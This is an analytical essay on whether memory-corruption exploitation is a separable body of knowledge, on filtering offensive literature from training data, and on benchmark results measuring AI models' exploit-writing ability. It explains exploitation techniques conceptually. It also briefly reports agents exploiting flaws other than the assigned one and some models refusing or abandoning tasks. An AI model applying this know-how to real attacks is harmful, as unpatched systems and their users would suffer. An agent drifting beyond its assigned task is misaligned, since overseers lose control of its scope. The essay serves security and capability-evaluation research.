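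Because ASLR randomizes memory addresses, an exploit often has to leak an address and adjust to it before it can take control. Five of the six targets made this easy by running scripts from the attacker, as browsers do with web pages. The script could read the leaked address and build the rest of the exploit as it ran. The sixth target, a file server, sent the leaked data back over the network. Writing such a script is ordinary programming, but people probably learn from earlier exploits which data to corrupt to get a leak, at least the first time.

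An attacker can get around CFI by changing only the program's data. When an overflow changes the administrator variable, for instance, every function call still goes where the programmer intended, so CFI detects nothing. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack. They note that all of the program's data needs protection, because which variables matter for security depends on what they represent in the program. For the same reason, an attacker can't learn from a technique paper which variable to change in a new target. The attacker has to understand what the program does with its data, and someone looking for vulnerabilities has to understand much the same thing.

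Browser sandboxes are designed on the assumption that attackers will corrupt some memory. V8's sandbox replaces ordinary addresses in web pages' objects with indexes into a table. An attacker who corrupts an index can select the wrong table entry but can't directly access an arbitrary address. Escaping the sandbox takes a further technique or another flaw. Specialists have published some ways to escape, which AI agents used in Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym tests. Lee and Brumley grade progress inside and outside the sandbox separately because they think each step of an exploit "demands different reasoning and different technical skill".

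The knowledge required also varies between flaws in the same engine. Lee and Brumley say that for type errors in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run, the path to a first primitive is short and documented in material on V8's internals. Exploiting flaws in V8's compiler, however, requires following a piece of JavaScript through several rounds of optimisation and keeping track of when V8 stops interpreting a function and starts running a compiled version. V8's own engineers also need this compiler expertise.

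Mitigations seem to cause much of the difficulty of exploitation. Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful cases with them on. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases without the defences, and in 45 of those with them. Erlingsson reports that attacks giving full control of Apple's client software have become much rarer since the company began deploying its defences in 2019, and that their market price has risen sharply. However, phones are unusually well defended. Erlingsson writes that the use of these protections is "the exception, not the rule", and considers the risk especially high for server software. An attacker facing a poorly defended server doesn't need many of the techniques required to exploit a phone or browser.

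### Three kinds of knowledge

These techniques rely mostly on general systems knowledge, such as how allocators reuse blocks, how functions return, how a compiler arranges variables and how an operating system loads a library. Roemer and colleagues refer readers to Intel's manuals for the details of x86. Low-level programming uses much of the same knowledge, so a filter could hardly remove it without damaging that ability.

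Named tricks are ideas for using those facts against a program, and people learn them mainly from offensive literature. The amount to learn varies a lot. Return-oriented programming is one powerful idea with a few variations, while attacks on allocators form a long catalogue that also goes out of date. Yun and colleagues describe a cache, added to Linux's default allocator for speed, that skipped the usual safety checks. It made old techniques usable again and new ones possible. Someone who had memorised the catalogue would still have to check which techniques work on the allocator version they were targeting.

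The tricks also appear in defensive writing, so a reader could learn the main ideas without reading an exploit write-up. Szekeres and colleagues wrote their survey to help people design better protections, and it explains the attacks step by step because a defender has to know which step each protection stops. Erlingsson's proposal is entirely about defence but describes grooming and what attackers gain from it. The LLVM guide for developers maps types of flaw to the checks that would block their exploitation, which also shows where the checks might fail.

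The remaining knowledge is specific to one target, and someone can get it only by reading the target's source code or running it in a debugger. An exploit writer has to know what lies next to a particular block of memory, which features of the program allocate memory of a given size, and which functions a CFI check will accept. Learning these facts is probably most of the work for a difficult target. Wang and colleagues explain that changing the Linux kernel's version or settings can alter its behaviour so much that each build needs its own strategy. Other processes use the kernel's heap at the same time, which adds noise, and a crash leaves little information about its cause. Filtering can't remove facts that an attacker discovers during the attack, though a model still needs the skill to discover them.

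Named tricks are therefore the best candidate for knowledge that is both specific to exploitation and contained in text. The effect of removing them depends on how easily someone could reinvent them. SHRIKE and ArcHeap suggest that automated search can replace some of this expertise when attempts take little compute and success is easy to check. The slow development of return-oriented programming suggests that other ideas are much harder to discover, even for people who have all the relevant manuals.

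### The contrast with discovery

Someone looking for vulnerabilities reads code, traces what the program does with outside data, and watches for common mistakes. Szekeres and colleagues trace memory corruption to errors such as failing to check whether an allocation succeeded, letting a loop run past the end of an array, letting a number overflow its storage, or freeing an object in an error handler but leaving a pointer to it. A reviewer can spot any of these without knowing what lies next to the affected data in memory.

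A short list of mistakes also accounts for many of the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The LLVM guide notes that memory corruption takes the top three places in a public ranking of the weaknesses behind these vulnerabilities. There is no equally short list for exploitation, because the same missing length check may require a different exploit in each program, and sometimes in each version of a program.

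Heelan and colleagues' work allows an unusually direct comparison, because they built part of SHRIKE by adapting a method for finding flaws. Both methods vary a language's existing tests. A tool for finding flaws often tries extreme numbers in the hope of a crash, and favours tests that reach new parts of the code. SHRIKE tried numbers likely to produce new block sizes, favoured short fragments that allocated or freed memory in new ways, and discarded any fragment that made PHP exit with an error. The researchers needed to know about exploitation to choose this different aim.

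Vulnerability discovery seems to need fewer named tricks than exploitation, and much less knowledge of how memory is arranged while the program runs, but their requirements overlap. Finding a flaw in V8's compiler takes compiler expertise, just as exploiting it does, and some types of flaw are obscure enough that people learn about them from security research. Discovery also depends heavily on facts about the target. The table compares the two, using rough judgements based on the works above.

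| Technique | General systems knowledge | Named tricks | Facts about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap grooming | How allocators place and reuse blocks | Making and filling holes | Which features allocate which sizes, and how much noise they add |
| Attacks on allocator records | How allocators keep track of free blocks | A long catalogue, often tied to versions | The allocator's version, and which records the flaw can reach |
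| Return-oriented programming | Machine instructions, the stack and calling conventions | Chaining fragments, with or without returns | Which fragments are in memory (tools can find them) |
| Canary bypass | Where compilers put canaries and when programs check them | Skipping the canary or corrupting another pointer | Exactly where the flaw can write |
| ASLR bypass | How systems load programs and libraries | Ways to turn memory corruption into a leak | Which data the program will reveal |
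| CFI bypass | How compilers check calls | Reusing whole functions, data-only attacks | Which functions the check allows, and which variables control access |
| Browser sandbox escape | The design of the engine and its compiler | Published escape routes, some tied to one engine | The exact build and its remaining weak points |
| Discovery, for comparison | The programming language and its common mistakes | Few for common flaws, more for obscure ones | How outside data moves through the code |

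## Whether exploitation is a specialised body of knowledge or a kind of programming

If people learn the named tricks of exploitation mostly from text, an AI company could try leaving that text out of a model's training data. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, argues for this. It describes offensive knowledge as "fairly narrow and self-contained", so a model trained without it would lose little else. The opposing view is that exploitation is programming on an unusual machine, and that anyone who programs well enough could work it out.

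### The argument for leaving the literature out

The argument comes partly from the post and partly from its author's replies to comments. It has four premises:

1. Compilers and operating systems apply mitigations automatically, so programmers never have to handle them.
2. Exploitation techniques, such as return-oriented programming, are therefore irrelevant to writing safe code.
3. Text about these techniques is easy to recognise, so an AI company can remove it and keep the text about common flaws.
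4. A model that hasn't read about the techniques won't be able to look them up or reinvent them until much later.

The post originally proposed removing much more. Its list included reports of particular vulnerabilities, whole classes of flaw such as heap overflows, and tools such as fuzzers, which try many inputs to find crashes. The author thought it more debatable whether to remove the source code of software that attackers often target, such as Linux's networking code.

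A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code. Some of that code would go online without review by anyone security-conscious, and attackers would take over the computers running it. Ideally the model would warn users about its limits, but the commenter expected people in a hurry to ignore the warning. A model trained on no code at all would at least not give users solutions that appear to work but contain security holes.

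The author replied that writing safe code does require knowing about common vulnerabilities, "which are often just normal bugs", and agreed that this information should probably stay in. But the author maintained that programmers don't need to know exploitation techniques or the details of particular flaws from the past few years, since those details mainly help someone attack unpatched machines. The reply convinced at least one reader.

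The original list would have removed much of what a model needs for discovery as well as exploitation. With this concession, the proposal keeps knowledge of what flaws look like and removes knowledge of what attackers do with them, so it depends on exploitation being more separable from coding than discovery is.

### Who needs to know about exploitation

The author seems right about most programmers. A programmer can add the missing length check to the toy contacts program without knowing what an attacker could have done with the overflow.

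But the people who build these automatic mitigations into compilers, operating systems, allocators and browsers have to understand the attacks they are trying to stop. *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, an undated draft by Bratus and Shubina opposing legal restrictions on exploits, points out that hackers prototyped both non-executable memory and ASLR before they became standard. When Windows XP gained non-executable memory in 2004, people described it as protection against buffer overflows, although attackers had been getting round such protection since 1997 by reusing existing code. Anyone who designs a mitigation without knowing about such attacks is likely to leave a similar gap.

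So the first premise is false for a fairly small group of programmers whose work protects everyone else. The LessWrong post suggests that people with a legitimate need for offensive knowledge could train narrow models. This might work for someone who only tests networks for weaknesses. It is less convincing for a compiler engineer, whose model wouldn't be very narrow because it would need to be good at compilers and also understand attacks on compiled programs.

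Exploitation also shares methods with ordinary programming tools. An exploit has to divert a running program from its usual path and keep it from crashing afterwards. Bratus and Shubina note that debugging, error recovery and patching a program while it runs depend on the same techniques. Their example is BlackICE Defender, a personal firewall whose developers had to use something resembling an exploit to integrate it with Windows.

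Bratus and Shubina have a reason to stress this overlap, since they want to show that a law against exploits would also catch harmless programming. The overlap is a better reason to doubt that filtering would work than to think it would damage coding ability. If a person can learn these methods from debugger manuals, a model trained without exploit write-ups could learn them there too. Filtering out the write-ups would then do little harm to the model's coding, but it would also do little to reduce its ability to write exploits.

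A model trained without offensive literature may still lose some general knowledge, because that literature teaches more than attacks. Bratus and Shubina, who have assigned articles from the hacker magazine *Phrack* in advanced courses at Dartmouth College, say the articles also serve as short introductions to most features of modern operating systems and programming languages. Textbooks probably cover much of the same material, though perhaps not from the same angle.

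The plan to remove reports of particular flaws while keeping text about common ones could also make a model worse at finding vulnerabilities. In research at the University of Maryland, Votipka observed experts and non-experts looking for vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process, but they differed in the variety of security experience that informed their searches. Votipka concluded that exposure to vulnerabilities is essential for finding them. A model might get that exposure from the reports that the LessWrong author would remove. The author acknowledges that models may need more examples than people do, but expects the effect on safe coding to be insignificant. Even if that is right, the effect on discovery could be larger.

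### Programming an accidental computer

The fourth premise, that a model couldn't soon reinvent the techniques, depends on what kind of activity exploitation is. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how hackers came to see their exploits as programs for the weird machine, the accidental computer that Dullien later formalized.

People usually think of a program as instructions that operate on input data. Dullien points out that the reverse description works equally well. From the attacker's side, the inputs are the instructions, because the attacker can choose them, and the contents of the target's memory are the data. This makes no practical difference while the software works properly, because inputs can only move it between states its designer intended.

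Dullien divides the computer's possible states into three sets. Each sane state corresponds to a state in the intended design. Transitory states occur briefly on the way from one sane state to another. The rest are weird states, where the program's normal operations have effects that nobody designed and that depend on how the attacker corrupted the memory.

The linked-list version of Dullien's password-keeping program shows how this works. Each record occupies three cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attacker stores a few records, another user stores theirs, and the attacker then flips one bit in an address so that it points one cell too far along. The program now reads a "record" that starts in the wrong place:

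| Cell | What it really holds | How the program now reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's own secret | A password |
| 2 | An address | A secret |
| 3 | The other user's password | The address of the next record |

The attacker knows the value in the first cell, because they stored it, and submits it as a password. The program returns the "secret" and then frees the record, as it always does after a successful request. To free a record, it writes a new address into the third cell, so the other user's password is now a number the attacker can predict. The attacker submits that number and receives the other user's secret.

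Apart from the flipped bit, every step is a request that any user could make, with no injected instructions, fragments of library code or other named techniques. The attack requires only a careful understanding of how the program stores and frees records, which any good programmer could have, though Dullien was already an expert in exploitation when he devised it.

Real software contains similar "weird instructions". Bratus and colleagues describe a memory allocator in which an overflow that corrupted the list of free blocks could make the normal bookkeeping write a value of the attacker's choice to a location the attacker also chose. They divide exploit writing into three steps: finding the parts of a program that let inputs affect its internal state, reducing those effects to primitives, and combining the primitives into a program. Programmers who have to use a badly documented library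 also work out what an unfamiliar system does by experiment and then build something from its parts.

The theory may also explain why so many techniques aim to take over the processor. Programming a weird machine is awkward because its instructions are undocumented and often clumsy. Dullien thinks attackers prefer to seize control of the processor because its instructions are clearly specified. On this view, return-oriented programming and similar techniques are mostly ways of getting back to ordinary programming. When a mitigation such as CFI blocks them, the attacker has to do more of the work on the weird machine itself. Technique papers probably help less there, because each target has different instructions.

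However, even if exploitation is a kind of programming, a programmer may not find it easy to learn alone. Writing a compiler is programming too, but few people would write a good one without reading how others had done it. Dullien compares a mitigation that blocks one method of attack to a ban on one idiom in a programming language. An attacker has to invent a replacement only once and can then reuse it against the same target. When attackers publish these replacements, other people don't have to invent them.

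The researchers who popularised the idea of weird machines also emphasise how specialised the field is. *Composition Patterns of Hacking* (Bratus, Bangert and colleagues) says that exploit developers study properties of software "that are not studied elsewhere". *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks* (Bratus, Arce and colleagues, 2014) calls offensive security a distinct engineering discipline "in all but the name", with its own jargon and informal curriculum. Exploitation can be a kind of programming and still have a large literature that saves its practitioners years of work.

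### What constraint solvers managed before language models

If exploitation is programming towards a precise goal, software given no exploit write-ups should be able to do some of it. Researchers tested this long before language models could write code. Their main tool was the constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy every condition in a list.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that generates exploits from security updates. Many updates repair a flaw by adding a check on the input, so an input that would fail the new check is likely to trigger the flaw in the old version. The system compares the two versions, identifies the added check, and uses a solver to find an input that would reach that check and fail it.

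Their running example is a program that calculates how much memory to reserve by adding 2 to an even input or 3 to an odd one. The computer stores these numbers in 32 bits, so a total of 2³² wraps round to 0. A very large input can therefore make the program reserve almost no memory. The update adds a check that the total, s, is greater than the input. For even inputs, the solver has to satisfy:

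input is even, and s = input + 2 (mod 2³²), and s ≤ input

The answer is 2³² − 2, which makes s equal to 0. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs trigger the flaw. Random testing would therefore almost certainly miss it, but a solver can find it from the conditions alone.

The system produced exploits for all five Microsoft programs that Brumley and colleagues tried, usually within minutes, but they counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit. One input let an outsider read protected files on a web server, and another froze Windows in an endless loop. The other three exploited memory flaws and at first only crashed the program or denied service. To take control, the attacker had to know how the program's memory was laid out, which changed on each run. The team repeated the attack until the layout happened to match.

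Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits, and that the system automated only one of the many steps needed to produce one. This criticism is fair for the three memory attacks, where the solver did little to turn a crash into control of the program, but less fair for the file-reading attack, which achieved an attacker's goal without such control.

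Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, went further and tried to automate both discovery and exploitation. Their system ran a program with unknowns in place of its inputs and recorded the conditions under which it would take each path. It then looked for an input x that satisfied:

bug(x) and exploit(x)

The first condition holds when the input breaks memory safety, for example by writing past the end of an item. The second holds when the processor will jump to the attacker's instructions and those instructions are intact. The two conditions roughly match the distinction between a PoC and an exploit, and they are written as formulas that a solver can handle together.

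Checking the two conditions requires different information. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of code that copies 12 bytes into a space declared as 10. The source code is clearly wrong, but the compiler may reserve 16 bytes, and then the extra two do no harm. Their system therefore searched for flaws using the source code, then ran the compiled program to get the real addresses and sizes before building the exploit formula.

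The system produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking an average of 114.6 seconds. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. Ten needed no human help. For five others, the user had to specify how the input should begin or what it should include, such as an "@" sign for a mail program, and for the remaining one, the user had to supply a complete web request. All of this help was for reaching the flaws. Once the system had reached one, writing the exploit was fairly routine. The system also generated 3,265 different exploits for a single flaw in an hour, which fits Dullien's claim that one way into a weird state permits a vast number of exploits.

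But these were easy targets. All 16 exploits relied on stack overflows or format-string flaws, where an outsider can control the template a program uses to print text. The team did not try to defeat ASLR or non-executable memory. They left heap overflows for later, calling them a straightforward extension.

Heelan strongly disputed this in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* and in earlier posts on the same blog. Heelan had built a similar system for a master's thesis in 2009 and thought the team had greatly overstated what its own system meant for real attacks. A heap exploit needs a way to rearrange the heap, and the input that triggers the flaw usually doesn't show how. A formula built only from that input is missing facts the solver needs, so a faster solver wouldn't help.

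In 2016 Heelan reviewed the field again, including the systems entered in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. According to Heelan, all of them still treated exploitation as two steps, finding an input that crashes the program and then turning it into an exploit in one go. Almost all still targeted stack overflows. Heelan found nobody working on ASLR, browsers or operating-system kernels, or using the idea of a primitive. Human exploit writers, by contrast, often discard most of the crashing input once they understand the flaw, and then use the flaw as one component of a longer program.

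Scale was also a problem. When Brumley and colleagues included every path through one more function in their analysis of a Windows network flaw, the formula grew from about 310,000 expressions to 6.5 million, and the solver ran out of memory. A modern browser has far more paths than that.

Heelan's later system, Gollum, divided exploitation into stages and used guided trial and error on each. It started from ten known heap overflows in the PHP and Python interpreters. Gollum first tried to build an exploit using a special allocator that granted any heap layout on request. If that worked, it searched for inputs that would produce the same layout with the real allocator. A person could take over any stage that the software couldn't handle. Gollum still didn't deal with ASLR or kernels, but its design supports the idea that exploitation is programming, because Heelan made progress by splitting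 the task into smaller parts and testing each one, much as a programmer would.

### How much a programmer would have to reinvent

The solvers did not invent the techniques they used. Avgerinos and colleagues gave their system two standard ways of redirecting a program and a database of about 20 ready-made pieces of attack code, and the system worked out where everything had to go. This shows that software can apply a known technique almost mechanically when the target is simple, but not that it can devise one. ArcHeap is better evidence that it can, because it rediscovered known attacks on allocators by random search, though its designers had to specify what counted as a useful result.

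For simple exploits, there may be little to reinvent. While teaching at the security company Immunity, Heelan saw students who had never used a debugger write exploits as good as the solver's within a couple of days. This suggests that the specialised knowledge needed for a basic exploit fits into a short course, though the students had teachers, so it isn't evidence that they could have worked out the techniques alone. Someone could easily give a filtered model that knowledge in a document.

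Harder techniques also require seeing what an attacker could do with a known fact. The standard C routine for printing text takes a template, which can include an option that writes the number of characters printed so far into memory. Any programmer could read about this option in a manual. Yet Bratus and colleagues say people didn't commonly understand that an attacker who controlled the template could use the option to write to an unexpected address. As with return-oriented programming, someone had to work out the attack from public information.

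Dullien writes that exploit developers tend not to publish formally, so much of their knowledge remains folklore, which often leads to duplicated effort and reinvention. This suggests that skilled people can derive at least some techniques without reading about them. However, most of those people already worked on exploitation or computer security, so they knew that such techniques were possible and roughly what to look for. A model that had read none of the offensive literature might lack that knowledge.

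The case for separability therefore shows that most programmers don't need the offensive literature and that it saves attackers a lot of work, but not that a strong programmer would fail to write exploits without it. The theory of weird machines makes it plausible that such a programmer could succeed, but includes no estimate of how long it would take. Success probably also depends on the target. Exploiting a poorly defended program may require only a simple idea and some patience with a debugger, while exploiting a modern browser may require several ideas that took specialists years to find.

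The LessWrong author didn't expect filtering to work forever. When one commenter worried about an AI "smart enough to learn how to hack computers from scratch", the author agreed that people should emphasise this limit. The author hoped filtering would buy time, because a filtered model would have to be capable enough either to find the missing information online or to invent it without knowing which mitigations people had built.

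The first of these conditions no longer offers much protection. AI agents can now search the web, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested on biology could already use a passage included in their prompt. An AI company can restrict what its own agents read, but not what someone gives to an open-weight model. Reinvention is harder, though perhaps not as hard as the author supposed. A model with a debugger can detect that a program's addresses change every time it starts, even if it has never read about ASLR.

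## How far models have lagged at exploitation

In February 2026, Anthropic researchers spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and found 22, of which 14 were of high severity. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*, that is nearly a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in 2025. The model was much worse at exploitation. Anthropic reports that it produced two working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, produced 181.

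### The two Firefox results

Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, with five attempts starting from each, or 250 in total. Opus 4.6 had found these crashes, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. To succeed, a model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript alone can't do. The engine ran without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences.

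A total of 181 exploits in 250 attempts would be a success rate of 72.4%, which matches the rate in *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. But almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. A model could look through all the crashes before choosing which to exploit, so it didn't have to use the one it started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, or about 11 exploits if the number of attempts stayed the same.

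The rise from 2 to 181 therefore mostly measures how reliably a model can pick out the easiest flaws in a set and exploit them. It is a poor guide to how many different flaws the model can exploit. Mythos Preview used four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. This is still an improvement, and reliability matters to an attacker who needs just one exploit. But the chance that a model could exploit a random flaw in Firefox is probably closer to 4.4% than to 72.4%.

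If attempts that gained some control over the processor without finishing the exploit count as successes, Mythos Preview's success rate barely changed when Anthropic removed the two flaws, going from 84.0% to 85.2%. So on the harder flaws, it usually got well past a simple crash but didn't finish the exploit. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 4.4% to 12.0% without the two flaws. One hypothesis in the summary is that it could tell the two flaws were promising but wasted its attempts on them because it couldn't exploit them.

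The number of flaws that models found in Firefox also rose sharply. Mythos Preview found 271 in Firefox 150, and Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April, against a previous record of 76 in March, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. The 271 flaws are not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 22, because by then Mozilla had built a system in which the model wrote and ran its own tests to check each finding. PPC Land credits the rise to these better methods as well as the better model. The exploitation test stayed the same for both models, so its results are easier to compare.

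### Where models stopped on V8

The Firefox test has only one grade between failure and a full exploit. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, has many more, so it better shows where a model gets stuck. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, with the sandbox and all of Google's other shipped mitigations turned on. A model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call.

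The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers:

1. Running the code that the patch changed.
2. Triggering the flaw, so that the old version behaves differently from the repaired one.
3. Gaining primitives inside the sandbox, such as reading and writing the memory there.
4. Gaining primitives outside the sandbox, such as leaking the addresses that ASLR hides or writing anywhere in the program's memory.
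5. Choosing where the processor jumps next and, finally, arbitrary code execution.

Software does all the grading. To check whether a model can read memory, for instance, the software hides a random number there and tests whether the model's code returns it. It repeats each check with a different heap layout, so an exploit that relies on a hardcoded address fails.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws some of the models took to each stage in at least one of three runs.

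| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could run the patched code for at least 38 flaws, but they were given the patch, so this mostly required reading. The weaker models triggered some flaws but rarely got further, while the stronger ones gained primitives inside the sandbox but couldn't escape it. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a second version of the test, the software also prompted models that stopped early or were running out of turns. Cheng and colleagues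 report that, counting both versions, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 flaws.

More turns probably wouldn't have helped the public models much, because their runs stalled with very different amounts of the budget left. After escaping the sandbox, Mythos Preview ran its own code for 18 of 21 flaws, so the sandbox seems to have been the main barrier in the spring of 2026. Even Mythos Preview spent most of its turns on the later stages. In its successful runs, it typically had primitives inside the sandbox within about 40 turns but needed between 110 and 200 to finish.

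Gemini 3.1 Pro gained primitives on more flaws than GPT-5.5 despite triggering fewer. This reversal disappeared in the version with extra prompts, where GPT-5.5 rose from 13 flaws to 22 and Gemini fell from 16 to 8, so it may not be a sign of separate abilities. Many of Gemini's runs ended early because of technical failures. The benchmark can also undercount triggered flaws, since a flaw in V8's compiler can make it produce wrong code without causing a crash that the benchmark would detect.

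ExploitBench measures the lag between triggering a known flaw and exploiting it. It doesn't test discovery, because the patch shows roughly where the flaw is.

### A wider range of targets

Of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues gave each agent the source code, a description of the flaw and a PoC, but withheld the patch. The agent had two hours to turn the PoC into code execution, with the standard mitigations off. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited.

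| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If 65% of the flaws can lead to code execution, the middle of the creators' estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the possible cases and Opus 4.6 under 3%. The share of exploitable flaws is uncertain because nobody has working exploits for all of them. All the models together, including some six-hour runs, exploited 239 flaws, so at least 27% of the full set is exploitable.

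A model's success rate can depend more on the choice of flaws than on the defences. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym with the sandbox off, and 44% of those in ExploitBench with it on. Epoch AI explains that ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, while ExploitGym doesn't select for exploitability. ExploitBench also gives models the patch and limits turns instead of time. The success rate on either benchmark is therefore a bad measure of the lag by itself, and comparing models on the same flaws is better.

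Mythos Preview was a tenfold improvement over Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 had already reached 54, so the jump looks more sudden if one compares only Anthropic's models. Mythos Preview also did much better than GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and worse on the kernel. Exploitation may therefore be several skills, which different companies' training improved by different amounts. The kernel numbers are small, though, and the two models used different agent software.

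Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits within half an hour and almost no more when given six hours, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits after two hours. So part of the difference was the ability to keep making progress on a long task, which isn't specific to exploitation. Other failures had little to do with technical skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding a flaw couldn't be exploited.

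Agents also found flaws they hadn't been asked to find. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw close to the original. Occasionally it decided that the original was useless and searched the program for another. Finding a second flaw was therefore sometimes easier than exploiting the first. Wang and colleagues don't count these cases as successes, which makes sense for measuring exploitation of a particular flaw, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

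Turning the mitigations back on widened the lag for every model. Mythos Preview kept 25 of its 107 exploits for ordinary programs, 17 of 38 for V8 and 3 of 12 for the kernel. GPT-5.5 kept 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 kept 3 of its 54, and no other model kept any.

### From a patch to an exploit

A fairer comparison of the two stages would test whether the same model, given the same flaws, can produce first a PoC and then an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), using N-days, whose patches show an attacker where to look.

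The team first used 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the source code changes and the severity rating, but had no access to the internet or to Mozilla's restricted notes on the flaw. As in CyberGym, a PoC had to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one. The team then gave each model its own PoCs and asked it for exploits. Models had three attempts at each stage.

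Claude Opus 4.8, a generally available model, was fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but far behind at exploiting them. Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 flaws and exploits for eight, while Opus 4.8 produced 11 PoCs and two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each. Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes and all 14 in roughly three hours. It produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

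The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled program and a standard tool's rough reconstruction of its code. Each exploit had to give an ordinary user complete control of the system. Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws and exploited eight. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and exploited none. In several attempts it gained read and write access to kernel memory and leaked an address that the system is designed to hide, but it couldn't combine these into a working exploit, even though they were most of the parts it needed.

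In the Windows results, Mythos Preview's 18 PoCs cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each, while its eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. An exploit therefore cost about 16 times as much as a PoC on average. The exploit total includes money spent on flaws the model failed to exploit, some of which may not have been exploitable at all.

These tests come from the company that makes the models, and they are weak evidence about unaided discovery because the patches gave the models a large hint about where to look. But they are good evidence of a lag between triggering a flaw and exploiting it, since each model had already triggered the Firefox flaws it was trying to exploit.

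The difference between models seems smaller where exploitation needs no memory corruption. Cheng and colleagues also had models find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and steal simulated funds from them. Mythos Preview exploited every contract in the set and took $35 million, while the next-best Claude model took about $20 million. On the Windows flaws, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits and the next-best Claude model produced none. This fits the idea that the two tasks are hard to separate when an attacker who recognises a flaw already knows most of what to do. However, the smart-contract test had only 12 cases, and one valuable contract can change the total a lot.

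### Whether discovery also jumped

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index to see whether Mythos Preview was unusual. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, people who argued that the two models were equally good were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April.

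Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation. Because the discovery benchmarks were already too easy for the best models, Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

This apparent jump in discovery came when the organisations were also searching much harder. They had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, which offered up to $100 million of free model use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said it hadn't found any entirely new types of flaw.

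The sceptics argue that discovery was already good before Mythos Preview. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding flaws, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off the model. This is relevant but not very strong evidence, because recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is much easier than picking it out of a large codebase without reporting a lot of harmless code.

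The other main example is curl, a widely used data-transfer program that several AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than the earlier tools did. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found.

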